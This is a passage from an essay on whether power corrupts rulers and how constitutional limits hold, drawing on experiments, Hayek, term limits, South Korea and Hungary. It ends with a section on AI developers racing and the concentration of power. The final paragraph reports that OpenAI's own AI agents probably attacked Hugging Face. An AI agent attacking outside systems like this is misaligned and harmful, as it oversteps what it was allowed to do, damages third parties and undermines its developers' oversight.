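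The two studies measured different traits, so both could be right. But Bendahan and colleagues gave people actual control over other people's money, while the undergraduates only recalled having power. Sturm and Antonakis warn that asking people to recall power can hint at how the experimenter expects them to behave. Some findings from this method have also failed to replicate. In 2016, the Many Labs 3 project repeated one such experiment at about twenty universities, and the combined results did not support the claim that recalling power makes people worse at seeing things from another person's point of view.

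None of these experiments closely resembles ruling a country. Bendahan and colleagues' participants were business students aged about 21, who earned $12 to $21 as leaders in the first experiment and an average of $59 in the second. Larger stakes might tempt more people, but a ruler, unlike an anonymous student, also has a public reputation to protect. Like the laboratory test of selectorate theory, these experiments can't show whether power makes people less willing to remain answerable.

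Enemark, Gibson, McCubbins and Seim (2016) recruited local politicians in Zambia who had narrowly won or narrowly lost an election. Luck decides many close elections, so the two groups should have been similar beforehand. In games played for money, the politicians who had held office were more likely to return favours. This is good evidence that holding office changes people, though not necessarily for the worse, because returning favours can be part of an honest bargain as well as a corrupt one.

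High office gives people both power over others and more control over their own lives. *Power corrupts, but control doesn't* separates the two and attributes the antisocial effects of high positions to power over others. If that is right, officials could have secure jobs and freedom to organise their own work without the same danger, as long as other people could challenge their decisions.

### Hayek on why the worst get on top

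The economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic argument about selection in "Why the Worst Get on Top", a chapter of *The Road to Serfdom* (1944). He argued that decent people would not end up running a fully planned economy. He was answering the many readers who thought such an economy would be humane if decent people ran it.

Hayek started from the claim that central planning requires a single ranking of society's goals. People disagree about that ranking, so planners have to impose one, and for that they need the support of a large, united group. Hayek thought the worst people were most likely to form such a group. He argued that uneducated people would agree with one another more easily than educated people, that those with few convictions would accept whatever they heard often enough, and that hatred of an enemy would unite people better than any positive programme. Once in power, the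 group would need officials willing to lie, intimidate and kill. Scrupulous people would refuse or fail to win promotion, and ruthless people would take their places.

The claim about planning is the weakest. Britain's Labour government nationalised coal, the railways and several other industries after 1945, then lost the 1951 election and left office. Hayek could reply that this was far from full central planning, which in practice has occurred only under authoritarian governments. But the Bolsheviks had banned rival parties several years before they adopted the first five-year plan in 1928, so in the Soviet Union, the most important case, dictatorship came before full planning.

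Hayek's account of who joins such movements is partly wrong. Nazi students won control of Germany's national student organisation in 1931, when most German voters still supported other parties. Of the 15 officials who met at Wannsee in January 1942 to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews, eight had doctorates. Education did not stop these people from uniting behind a brutal programme. His point about enemies holds up better, since fear of enemies did much to unite the long-lived revolutionary governments that Levitsky and Way studied.

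Hayek's claim about cruel work is the most important because it doesn't depend on planning and could apply to any government that needs people to do things most would find repugnant. Adam Scharpf and Christian Gläßel (2020) tested a related idea with records of all 4,287 army officers who served in Argentina between 1975 and 1983. Officers whose careers had gone badly were more likely to join the secret police, where they could hope to do better. This supports Hayek's view that cruel work becomes a path to promotion. But these officers stood out for their stalled careers, and many may have been no crueller than their colleagues.

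Governments may not need to select cruel people to carry out violence. Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) follows a German police battalion of about 500 men, most of them middle-aged reservists from Hamburg. Before the battalion's first massacre of Jews in Poland, in July 1942, the commander offered to excuse older men who did not feel able to take part. Only about a dozen stepped forward at first, although others avoided the shooting later. If so many ordinary recruits will kill when their commander asks, selection can't explain all of a regime's violence.

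Selection can still have a large effect at the top of an organisation, because it accumulates with each promotion. Suppose that 10% of new recruits are ruthless and that ruthless people are twice as likely as others to be promoted each time. After five promotions, about 78% of those left will be ruthless, even though nobody has changed. If ruthless people were instead half as likely to be promoted, fewer than 1% of those at the top would be ruthless.

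Hayek's "worst" people also need not be greedy. A ruler with sincere convictions can be as ruthless as a greedy one, as Pol Pot was, so selection for ruthlessness would be hard to detect in a ruler's stated aims.

### Who wants to work for the government

Economists have looked for selection at a much earlier stage, among students choosing a career. For a 2017 study, Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang asked several hundred final-year students in Bangalore, India, to roll a die 42 times in private and report the results, with higher numbers earning more money. Nobody could prove that a particular student had lied, but an honest student would very rarely report a total far above average. Students who appeared to cheat were more likely to want a government job. The researchers also gave the task to government nurses, and those who reported higher totals were more often absent from work without a valid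 reason, which suggests that the task measures something relevant to official conduct.

Sebastian Barfort and colleagues (2019) used a similar dice game with students in Denmark, one of the world's least corrupt countries, and found the opposite. The more honest students preferred public service, while dishonest ones cared more about money and preferred better-paid private jobs. Barfort and colleagues concluded that raising public salaries in Denmark would attract more dishonest applicants.

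The obvious explanation is that dishonest people have more reason to apply for government jobs when officials can take bribes or miss work without punishment. But India and Denmark differ in many other ways, and both studies recorded career preferences, which may not match the jobs people eventually take. Corruption also does not always attract dishonest recruits. A later study by Jordan Gans-Morse and colleagues (2021) found that at two universities in Russia, where corruption is widespread, students who wanted public-sector jobs were less willing to cheat than those who wanted private-sector ones.

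Elected politicians may differ from civil servants. Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues (2017) compared Swedish politicians with the rest of the population, using the tests of intelligence and leadership that young men took for military service. Politicians scored higher on both, even than their own brothers, and came from a broad range of social classes. This is good evidence that a democracy can attract able people without drawing them all from an elite. It is little evidence of their honesty, though, and an able politician who wanted to stay in power forever would be more dangerous than an incompetent one with the same aim.

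Institutions may therefore influence the intentions of the people who take office as well as what they do there. To see how this affects the main question, let s be the share of new rulers with benign intentions, and let p again be the chance that such a ruler ends up with authoritarian power under weak limits. If rulers with bad intentions always do, the overall chance of authoritarian power is:

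sp + (1 − s)

Suppose 80% of rulers start out well-meaning and 20% of those go on to abuse power. If all the other rulers abuse power too, the total is 36%. If weak limits also attract worse candidates, so that only 40% of rulers start out well-meaning, the total rises to 68%. An observer might conclude that power had become more corrupting, although well-meaning rulers were no more likely to abuse it than before.

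People can also influence institutions. Bidner's *The Allocation of Political Power when Power Corrupts* (2018) offers a preliminary model in which every leader starts out good but may turn bad in any period. The public supports only good leaders, so a leader who turns bad will lose office unless he has already paid for repression. He has to decide whether to pay before he knows if he will turn bad.

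Suppose that office is worth 10 per period, repression reduces that by 5, and a leader values each period at 0.9 times the one before. If he always represses, he keeps office for good, which is worth 5/(1 − 0.9), or 50. If he skips repression once, he keeps office only if he stays good, which has probability λ. In that case he receives 10 now and expects 45 later, so skipping repression is worth 55λ. He therefore represses unless λ is above about 91%.

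A leader who is still good may thus build a police state because he has a 10% chance of turning bad and losing public support. This result depends on Bidner's assumption that good leaders want office as much as bad ones do. A leader committed to remaining answerable to the public would want to be removed if he turned bad, so he would have no reason to build a police state.

### Malevolent rulers and their circumstances

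David Althaus and Tobias Baumann's *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020) applies the idea of selection to the worst rulers. People who are unusually narcissistic, psychopathic, manipulative or sadistic tend to want power more than others do and have fewer scruples about how they get it, so they are probably more common among rulers than in the general population. The paper names Hitler, Stalin and Mao as likely examples of such rulers. Althaus and Baumann feared that advanced technology could allow a similar ruler to make his regime permanent, and recommended research into hard-to-cheat tests for these traits.

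Biographers infer a ruler's cruelty largely from the conduct it is supposed to explain, so the argument has the same weakness as Mainwaring and Pérez-Liñán's scores. Earlier evidence is scarce because few future dictators attract much attention when young.

Critics also reply that much of what such rulers did has an institutional explanation. Stalin's purge of his generals, for example, resembles the coup-proofing of many other dictators. Where coups have been common, rulers may learn to be ruthless, or those who aren't may be overthrown. In Iraq, Abd al-Karim Qasim spared the life of Abd al-Salam Arif, a former ally convicted of plotting against him. Arif became president after the coup of February 1963, and the new government had Qasim shot. A later Iraqi ruler could conclude from this that mercy was dangerous without being a sadist.

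Institutions are also a weak predictor of how much dictatorships use torture. James Vreeland examined 109 dictatorships between 1985 and 1996 using a five-point scale, on which higher scores meant more torture. Those that allowed more than one party averaged 3.1, and those that did not averaged 2.8, perhaps because people in more open dictatorships are more willing to challenge the government. But the difference is less than a third of a standard deviation, so most of the variation has other causes, which could include rulers' personalities.

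Coup-proofing also poorly explains violence against people who could never have staged a coup. In 1937 and 1938 the Soviet police shot about 680,000 people, most of them ordinary citizens. The historian Oleg Khlevniuk argues that Stalin wanted to destroy potential traitors before a war began. That motive is strategic, but many governments have feared war without shooting their own citizens on that scale.

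Stalin's death in March 1953 offers a partial test. Within weeks his successors announced an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners, and mass executions never returned. Yet the ruling party, the secret police and the planned economy all remained, and Soviet citizens still had no lawful way to remove their leaders. This suggests that Stalin's character caused much of the violence. But his successors had also lived in fear of him, and each had a selfish reason to stop any colleague from gaining the same power. They had Lavrenty Beria, the former head of the secret police, shot that December. When they removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, they let him retire on a pension.

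## Whether rules can hold an elected leader who wants to escape them

No country can be sure that it will choose well-meaning leaders or that they will stay that way, so it needs limits that work no matter who wins. But a constitution depends on people to enforce it. When a president ignores it, they have to refuse his orders, vote him out or protest in large numbers, and each of them may wait to see whether the others act first.

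### Why a written limit needs people behind it

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treated the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. Suppose a country has two groups, A and B, and a ruler who can break the constitution to take 3 from one or both. A group that resists loses 1. If both resist, the ruler falls before he can take anything. If only one resists, he survives and keeps what he took. The table lists A's result first, then B's.

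| | The ruler robs both groups | The ruler robs only A |
|---|---|---|
| **Both resist** | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |
| **Only A resists** | −4, −3 | −4, 0 |
| **Only B resists** | −3, −4 | −3, −1 |
| **Neither resists** | −3, −3 | −3, 0 |

If the ruler robs both groups, each should resist if it expects the other to resist, and keep quiet otherwise. The same constitution could therefore bind a ruler in one country and fail in another, even if people in both wanted the same things. A clear rule helps because everyone knows when to act. If the constitution bans a third term, each group can expect the other to recognise a third term as a breach.

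If the ruler robs only A, B does better to stay out whatever A does. B has a reason to help only if it may need A's help later. Suppose that after B abandons A, the ruler robs one group every year and chooses B half the time. B then loses an average of 1.5 a year. If B values each year at d times the one before, it should help A when 1 ≤ 1.5d/(1 − d), which means when d is at least 0.4. If B expects to be the victim only one year in twenty, d has to be at least 0.87. If in that second case the ruler also gives B a third of whatever he takes from A, B does better not to help, however patient it is. A would-be autocrat therefore benefits from robbing an unpopular group first and sharing the proceeds.

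Weingast applied his argument to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. Charles II had driven his Whig opponents out of local government with the help of their rivals, the Tories. His brother James II then turned on the Tories as well, and leaders of both parties joined to replace him. The Declaration of Rights of 1689 listed things no monarch could do, such as raise taxes without Parliament, making later breaches easier to recognise. But William of Orange had landed with a large Dutch army, so the English groups did not have to defeat James alone.

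On this view, democracy lasts only if the people able to destroy it gain more by obeying its rules. Many constitutions fail this test, and Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012) estimate that half of the democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 failed within sixteen years. Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast (2015) argue in *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution* that a lasting constitution also has to lower the stakes of politics. A party has less reason to support a leader who promises never to lose an election if it expects to keep its property and freedom after a loss.

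Bidner, Francois and Trebbi (2015), in *A Theory of Minimalist Democracy*, doubt that ordinary citizens are what makes leaders accept defeat in every country. Many countries hold competitive elections but lack a free press or reliable courts. If citizens there were strong enough to make a leader accept defeat, they should also be able to demand a free press and reliable courts.

In their model, other members of the elite enforce elections by threatening a coup. A coup would hurt them too, so a leader who has ignored a defeat can offer to forget the matter and hold fair elections in future. But voters like him less after the breach, so his rivals can't return to the same contest as before. This makes his offer less attractive to them and the threat of a coup more believable. The model also predicts that elections will be weaker where a leader can easily share the profits of office, such as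 oil money, because he can pay his rivals to accept his rule.

A leader who wants to break the rules needs judges, officers and civil servants to go along with him, which gives these officials a coordination problem. An official who expects his colleagues to obey an illegal order risks his career by refusing it. Apolte (2022), in *A theory of autocratic transition by government leaders*, finds that popularity, corruption and a weak separation of powers all help a government get officials to act together outside the constitution.

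### Taking limits apart by legal means

A leader who sends tanks to parliament openly breaks the rules. Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, found that such sudden seizures of power by sitting leaders had become rarer since the Cold War, while executive aggrandisement had become more common. In executive aggrandisement, an elected leader weakens checks on power step by step, often by legal means. Svolik, in *Polarization versus Democracy*, counted the cases since 1973 in which Freedom House had lowered a country's rating, and concluded that takeovers by elected leaders had become the most common way for democracies to break down.

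It is hard to coordinate against a leader who uses legal steps because people can honestly disagree about whether he has broken any rule. *Transitional justice and authoritarian backsliding* (Nalepa, 2020) describes how this happened in Poland. After communism fell, parliament passed laws to expose judges who had collaborated with the old secret police, but the constitutional court struck the laws down. When the Law and Justice party won power in 2015, it began replacing judges with its supporters and presented this as the overdue removal of communists from the courts. In 2018 President Andrzej Duda told protesters that many Poles felt threatened by Supreme Court judges who had sentenced members of the opposition under martial law in the 1980s.

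A sincere anti-communist might have done the same as a politician who wanted to control the courts. Nalepa found in surveys that Poles could strongly support the rule of law and still approve of the party, especially if they saw its reforms as a way of dealing with the communist past. This fits the model she developed with Chiopris and Vanberg, in which voters can't tell an ideologue from a closet autocrat. But some supporters may have adopted the party's explanation because they already liked the party, in which case their loyalty partly caused their uncertainty.

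In the earlier example from Chiopris and colleagues' model, voters who want a policy change of 0.5 accept a reform of 0.8, despite a 25% chance that the leader is an autocrat. They lose 0.09 if he proves to be an ideologue and 0.73 if he proves to be an autocrat. Their expected loss is 0.25, exactly what they would lose by replacing him. A quarter of the time, voters who made a reasonable decision lose almost three times as much as they would have by voting him out.

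Expanding a leader's powers is dangerous even if he is sincere, because his successor inherits them. Grillo and colleagues describe a model by Howell and Wolton in which this prospect helps the leader who expanded the powers. Voters who agree with him become more afraid of losing, since a rival could now use the same powers to change far more than before. An ideologue who weakened the courts only to pass his policies may come to think that he can't safely let his opponents govern, which would give him a new reason to hold on to office.

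Courts and legislatures can also allow a leader too much power at first. In a model by Howell and colleagues that Grillo and colleagues review, a legislature accepts a modest increase in a president's powers because it may want him to have them in an emergency. The legislature can refuse when he later asks for more, but he keeps the powers he already has, so it judges each new request from a worse position.

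### Whether voters punish their own side

Svolik argues that voters may see clearly that a leader is damaging democracy and vote for him anyway, because they dislike the other party's policies even more. In his model, electoral manipulation of size m lowers a voter's utility by m². If the leader's policies give her 0.04 more utility than the rival's, she will tolerate manipulation of up to 0.2. If polarisation raises the difference to 0.64, she will tolerate up to 0.8, although she values democracy as much as before.

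Matthew Graham and Svolik tested this in the United States in *Democracy in America?* (2020). They asked people to choose between pairs of invented candidates whose party, policies and other traits varied at random. Some candidates held an undemocratic position, such as closing polling stations in areas that supported the other party or ignoring court rulings by judges the other party had appointed. These candidates lost about 11.7% of their vote on average, but only 3.5% when the two candidates differed in policy and party as they usually do in real elections. Only about 13% of respondents would abandon an undemocratic candidate of their own party if that meant voting for the other party.

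A minority of that size can still decide a close election. If 13% of the voters for a leader's party switched sides, a party that would normally win by 52% to 48% would lose by about 45% to 55%, but one that would normally win by 60% to 40% would still win with about 52%. Voters therefore provide the least protection against the most popular leaders.

People might act differently in a real election, because choices between invented candidates have no consequences. Graham and Svolik also studied a 2017 congressional election in Montana in which the Republican candidate assaulted a journalist the night before the vote, after many people had already voted by post. They compared postal votes with those cast on the day and found that the candidate lost support in politically moderate areas but not in strongly partisan ones. This pattern matches their experiment, although the assault was not an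 attack on elections.

Research in Poland suggests that this depends partly on what voters have learned to expect from democracy. *The Demand Side of Democratic Backsliding* reports that voters who believed more strongly in liberal democracy were more likely to punish undemocratic candidates, including those of their own party. *Democratic Backsliding in Poland in Light of Rule of Law Accountability* (Chiopris and Nalepa, 2024) describes an experiment run around the 2019 election. When people were unsure of a leader's intentions, those with less experience of democratic rule were more willing to re-elect him after sweeping reforms. Svolik's explanation and the one based on hidden intentions could be true of different voters in the same election, and a leader could win by combining votes from both groups.

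### The record of term limits

A term limit should be one of the easiest rules to enforce, since anyone can see when a president has broken it. It also forces a ruler out before he has more reasons to fear leaving. In *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits*, Ginsburg, Melton and Elkins (2011) compared historical constitutions with how long leaders served. They found that leaders in established democracies nearly always obeyed term limits, partly because the limits are so clear.

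The record since 2000 is less reassuring. In *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (2020), Mila Versteeg and colleagues found that about a third of the presidents who reached the end of their last permitted term tried to stay in power. About two-thirds of those attempts succeeded, which implies that more than one in five presidents who reached a term limit got past it.

Most of these leaders amended the constitution, and none simply ignored it. Others adopted a new constitution and claimed that their earlier terms no longer counted, asked a friendly court to reinterpret the term limit, delayed the election, or handed the office to someone they expected to control. Vladimir Putin used the last method in 2008, when he became prime minister under Dmitry Medvedev. He returned to the presidency four years later. These methods replace an obvious breach with a legal dispute,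 which makes it harder for opponents to agree on when to resist.

Versteeg and colleagues found that when leaders failed to evade term limits, the reason was usually broad public or political resistance rather than the courts. Colombia was an exception. Álvaro Uribe had already obtained an amendment that let him serve a second term, but in 2010 the Constitutional Court blocked a referendum on a third, and he left office. In Nicaragua, Supreme Court judges had set aside the limit that barred Daniel Ortega from running again in 2009.

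Some presidents who leave on time had too little support to stay anyway, so not every on-time departure shows that term limits work. Ideology is a poor guide to which presidents will try to evade them. Uribe and Venezuela's Hugo Chávez both tried, though Ginsburg and colleagues note that the two had almost nothing in common politically. In an earlier draft, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2010) quote Simón Bolívar, who led much of South America to independence, warning that when a ruler stays long in power, the people get used to obeying and he gets used to commanding. Bolívar changed his mind once he held office, and in 1826 he proposed a constitution for Bolivia with a president for life.

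Stricter wording has not solved the problem. Honduras's constitution removed from office any president who even proposed changing the ban on re-election. In 2009 soldiers flew President Manuel Zelaya out of the country for planning a referendum that his opponents saw as a first step towards changing the ban. But in 2015 the Supreme Court set the ban aside, and President Juan Orlando Hernández won a second term in 2017. Bolivia's 1880 constitution had a gentler rule that applied any change in the presidential term only to later presidents. Such a rule lets the public change the limit but removes the sitting president's personal reason to ask for a change.

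### South Korea in December 2024

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television. He accused the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, of paralysing the government and sympathising with North Korea. A military decree banned all political activity, including the Assembly's, and placed the media under military control. Police blocked the Assembly's gates and special forces broke into the building.

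The constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's members demand it. Thousands of citizens gathered outside, some members climbed the fence, and staff barricaded the doors. About two and a half hours after the announcement, all 190 members who had got inside voted to end martial law, and Yoon complied before dawn. Eighteen of the 190 belonged to his own party, whose leader had opposed the declaration at once.

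The Assembly impeached him eleven days later, and in April 2025 the Constitutional Court unanimously removed him. In February 2026 a court in Seoul convicted him of leading an insurrection and sentenced him to life in prison.

Yoon is a rare example of a leader who openly tried to escape strong limits and failed. His failure counts against the view that limits last only as long as a leader respects them. But the rule also depended on how people acted. The Constitutional Court said the Assembly had been able to vote so quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly. An army commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag members out of the chamber. If the officers on the scene had been more willing to obey, the Assembly might never have reached a majority.

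The breach was also unusually easy to recognise. Many Koreans remembered the last period of martial law, in 1980, when soldiers killed large numbers of protesters in Gwangju. Yoon was already very unpopular, and he moved too suddenly to find a credible legal excuse. *Democracy in Trouble* compares pairs of similar countries in which elected leaders attacked democracy, and finds that democracy survived where the leaders made serious mistakes. South Korea fits that pattern, so its experience is weaker evidence of how well its institutions would have constrained a patient and popular president.

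Most of the ruling party stayed loyal to Yoon even after he tried to suspend parliament. Almost all of its members boycotted the first vote to impeach him, which failed. The second passed with 204 votes, four more than it needed, and most of his party voted against it.

### Hungary from 2010 to 2026

Viktor Orbán became famous in 1989 as a young liberal who demanded free elections in communist Hungary. As prime minister from 1998 to 2002, he lacked the two-thirds majority in parliament needed to amend the constitution, and he left office after narrowly losing an election. In 2010 his party, Fidesz, and a small ally won about 53% of the vote and 68% of the seats, which let them change the constitution without anyone else's agreement.

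One clause of Hungary's constitution required four-fifths of parliament to agree on the rules for drafting a new one. But two-thirds could repeal the clause, and Fidesz did so within months of taking office. It then passed a new constitution with only its own side's votes. The government took control of appointments to the Constitutional Court, increased the number of judges and limited the court's power over taxes and spending. It also forced hundreds of ordinary judges to retire by cutting their retirement age from 70 to 62. The European Union's top court ruled against this in 2012, but by then the government had replaced many of the judges.

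New election laws gave a large advantage to whichever party came first. In 2014 Fidesz and its ally won 45% of the vote and kept two-thirds of the seats. Businessmen close to the government bought much of the press, and in 2018 they gave hundreds of outlets to a single pro-government foundation. Parliament approved most of these steps by the required majority, and none of them resembled Yoon's martial law.

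Orbán's two periods in office nearly allow a comparison of the same leader under different limits. He governed within the constitution and left after losing an election when he lacked a two-thirds majority, but rewrote the constitution once he had one. However, his aims may have changed in between. In 2009, while still in opposition, he told supporters that a single political force could dominate Hungary for the next fifteen to twenty years. His case is good evidence that a supermajority can let a leader remove the checks on his power, but much weaker evidence that having one corrupted a leader who had meant to respect those checks.

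Orbán lost the April 2026 election after sixteen years in power. Tisza, led by the former Fidesz insider Péter Magyar, won just over half of the vote and more than two-thirds of the seats, and Orbán conceded that night. Hungarians had been unable to check their government effectively, but they could still lawfully remove it, so Orbán never held fully authoritarian power. The election laws that had favoured Fidesz for years rewarded the largest party, so they enlarged Tisza's majority once Fidesz fell behind.

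It is hard to know whether Orbán conceded from principle or because he had no choice. The margin was too large to dispute, and a refusal might have split his officials and the police. If the result had been close, his control of the courts and the media would have mattered more, and whether he conceded would have depended more on his intentions.

Magyar now has the same power to rewrite the constitution that Orbán had in 2010. He campaigned on limiting prime ministers to two terms, which would bind him, but his two-thirds majority could also repeal such a limit. Poland's voters removed Law and Justice in 2023, but the new government lacked the votes to override presidential vetoes, which slowed its efforts to repair the courts. *Democratic Restoration and Its Tradeoffs* describes how hard it is for such governments to restore institutions, deliver promised policies and stay within the law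 at the same time. A large majority makes this easier but leaves more to the winner's restraint. The voters may be less of a danger, since Frederiksen, Willer and Petersen found in *No Need for Revenge* that supporters of the winning side in Poland did not respond with vengeful or undemocratic attitudes.

van Lit (2026), in *Autocratic Counterfactuals*, looked for the institutions that best protect democracies from their own leaders. He took 50 cases since 1990 in which an elected leader began to weaken democracy. He then matched as many as he could to a democracy in the same region where this did not happen and which had been similar for the previous two years, except in one respect. He repeated this for 21 different factors, including courts, legislatures and the media. Lower ideological polarisation consistently reduced the chance of decline, but no single formal institution had a comparable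 effect.

This fits the coordination argument, because polarised groups are less willing to defend each other. It doesn't show that courts and legislatures are useless. Each test changed only one factor, so it could not detect institutions that work only in combination, and with so few cases it could have missed moderate effects. Some of the matches were also poor. For oversight of the executive, 28 of the 41 pairs differed by more than van Lit's own standard for similarity allowed. In his data, Hungary's decline begins in 2006, four years before Orbán returned to power, so the comparison uses the country's institutions under a different government.

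### Whether distrust weakens the virtue it relies on

Limits on a leader ultimately depend on people who will take risks to defend them, such as the Koreans who went to the Assembly at night. This strengthens the economist Bruno Frey's objection to Hume's advice that constitutions should treat everyone as a knave. *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues* (1997) argues that people treated as untrustworthy stop behaving well for its own sake. Strict controls give them a selfish reason to obey but weaken the moral one, and if the moral reason weakens by more than the selfish one adds, people behave worse.

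Frey's evidence came partly from Switzerland, where people evaded less tax in cantons that gave citizens more direct say over government. Such cantons may differ in other ways, but experiments have found similar effects. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000) studied day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, that began to fine parents for collecting their children late. Lateness roughly doubled, apparently because parents now saw the extra care as a service they could pay for, and lateness stayed high after the fines ended.

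Whether this defeats Hume's advice depends on how well the controls work. Suppose that 20% of officials would abuse an unchecked office and the rest would not. If controls prevent 90% of attempted abuses, abuse falls to at most 10%, even if every official loses their scruples. If controls prevent only 30%, abuse rises above 20% once more than about 11% of the honest officials lose their scruples. Weak controls that people find insulting are therefore worse than strong controls or none.

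Frey's examples also concern ordinary citizens, whereas the checks that matter most apply to a few powerful leaders. The people who write a constitution can trust citizens while distrusting leaders. Frey's own remedy, more direct democracy, does this by giving citizens more responsibility and politicians less freedom. The philosopher Philip Pettit's answer in *Republicanism* (1997) was to design rules first for people who mean well and to keep heavy penalties for those who prove that they don't. A term limit suits this approach because it applies to every president, good or bad, without implying wrongdoing by any of them.

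## Whether AI could concentrate power without anyone intending it

Citizens can defend constitutional limits most easily when a leader openly tries to escape them. Some researchers think advanced AI could leave people subject to powers they cannot remove even if nobody tries to escape those limits. Companies, officials and voters could each make choices that seemed reasonable at the time but together left the public unable to hold anyone to account.

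Versions of this argument differ on the initial cause. AI developers may race to build more powerful systems because each distrusts the others. Governments may neglect people whose work they no longer need. More broadly, people may lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over tasks that only humans could do. The last two are mostly forecasts, but the race among developers has been under way for more than ten years.

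### Why well-meaning developers might race

Suppose two companies are trying to build the first superintelligence, and each believes it would use the technology well. Each values its own victory at 10, a victory by the other at v, and a disaster in which nobody controls the AI at 0. If both work carefully, there is no disaster and each has an even chance of winning. If only one cuts corners, there is a 20% chance of disaster, and if disaster is avoided, that company wins nine times out of ten. If both cut corners, the risk of disaster rises to 40%, and otherwise their chances are even. The table gives the average result for one company.

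| | Distrusts its rival (v = 2) | Trusts its rival (v = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| **Both are careful** | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| **It cuts corners and its rival is careful** | 7.4 | 7.8 |
| **It is careful and its rival cuts corners** | 2.2 | 6.6 |
| **Both cut corners** | 3.6 | 5.4 |

A company that distrusts its rival does better by cutting corners, whatever the rival does. If both companies reason this way, each ends up with 3.6 instead of the 6 it could have had. A company that trusts its rival does better by being careful, whatever the rival does. With these numbers, the better choice changes when v is about 5.2.

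Two companies racing to develop AI could concentrate power even if neither is greedy. Each races because it fears what the other would do with that power, so a founder who worries more about an AI dictatorship may race harder. But the race is not inevitable, because rivals can build trust, for example by letting outsiders inspect their work.

### OpenAI from 2015 to 2026

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives*, a collection that became public largely through Musk's later lawsuit. In June 2015 Altman proposed that a foundation should own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Where it was unclear what that meant, five people, including Altman and Musk, would decide, and the proposal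 gave the public no say in choosing or removing them.

They founded OpenAI as a nonprofit that December. Musk particularly feared DeepMind, an AI company that Google had bought in 2014. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016* quotes his complaint about DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

By 2017 OpenAI's leaders had concluded they would need billions of dollars for computing power. In emails that OpenAI (2024) published to defend itself against Musk, its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, asked to go from 600 specialised processors to 5,000. He thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, would ultimately need less than $10 billion of hardware. He also wanted "an overwhelming hardware advantage" over competitors. Musk forwarded an article about China's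 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and said it was perhaps "another reason to change course". Greg Brockman, another founder, replied that they should start a for-profit company in 2018.

They then fell out over who would control it. Musk wanted a majority of the shares, full control and the job of chief executive. According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out*, he said he wanted to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars and needed full control because he had suffered before from not having it.

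Sutskever and Brockman answered Musk in September 2017 with a warning that he could end up with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", although he had told them he did not want it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. They reminded him that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an AGI dictatorship, and argued that it should not create a structure in which he could become a dictator if he chose. They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and how AGI related to his political goals. Like Hume, they considered both the person seeking an office and what the office would allow him to do.

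The same day, Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made "a firm commitment to stay", according to Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. He resigned as co-chair in February 2018. The next year, OpenAI set up a company controlled by the nonprofit and capped its investors' profits.

OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were gone. The board had the legal power to remove him, but it could not run the company without the employees who supported him. Selectorate theory would predict this, since the employees were a larger part of his winning coalition than the directors.

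In 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit, and dropped the cap on investors' profits. The nonprofit kept the right to appoint the company's directors and initially held about 26% of the shares.

Musk had sued in 2024, a year after founding a rival company, xAI. He wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and a reversal of the 2025 changes (Free Press Journal, *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*). After a three-week trial in May 2026, the jury took two hours to decide that he had sued too late. It did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026). The jury was only advisory (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026), but the judge accepted its verdict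 and dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal.

According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026), OpenAI's lawyers argued at the trial that the cost of advanced AI had made a more commercial structure necessary. The emails partly support this argument. In 2017, Musk and the other founders all came to think that OpenAI needed a for-profit company, though they disagreed about almost everything else. But each side chose which emails to publish, and both wanted to win the lawsuit.

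OpenAI's need for money explains why it took investors, but it explains less well who ended up in control. The founders rejected Musk's terms even though he was their main source of funds, so they had some freedom to choose. They also chose to enter the race. Altman's belief that nobody could stop AI helped produce another company trying to build it. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and Musk founded xAI in 2023, both partly because they distrusted the companies already in the race.

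### Anthropic's pledge and the calls for a slowdown

Anthropic presented itself as a more cautious developer, and in 2023 it promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped that promise when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

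This change is good evidence of competitive pressure, because Anthropic made its caution depend on how close its rivals were. It also shows that a company's promise is a weak constraint if the company can rewrite it alone. If every developer adopted the same rule, at most one could have a significant lead, and in a close race none would, so nobody would pause. But no law or investor is known to have forced the change, and Anthropic could have kept its promise and accepted the risk of falling behind.

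Later that year, developers showed that they could stop some work. In July, OpenAI concluded that its own AI agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks.

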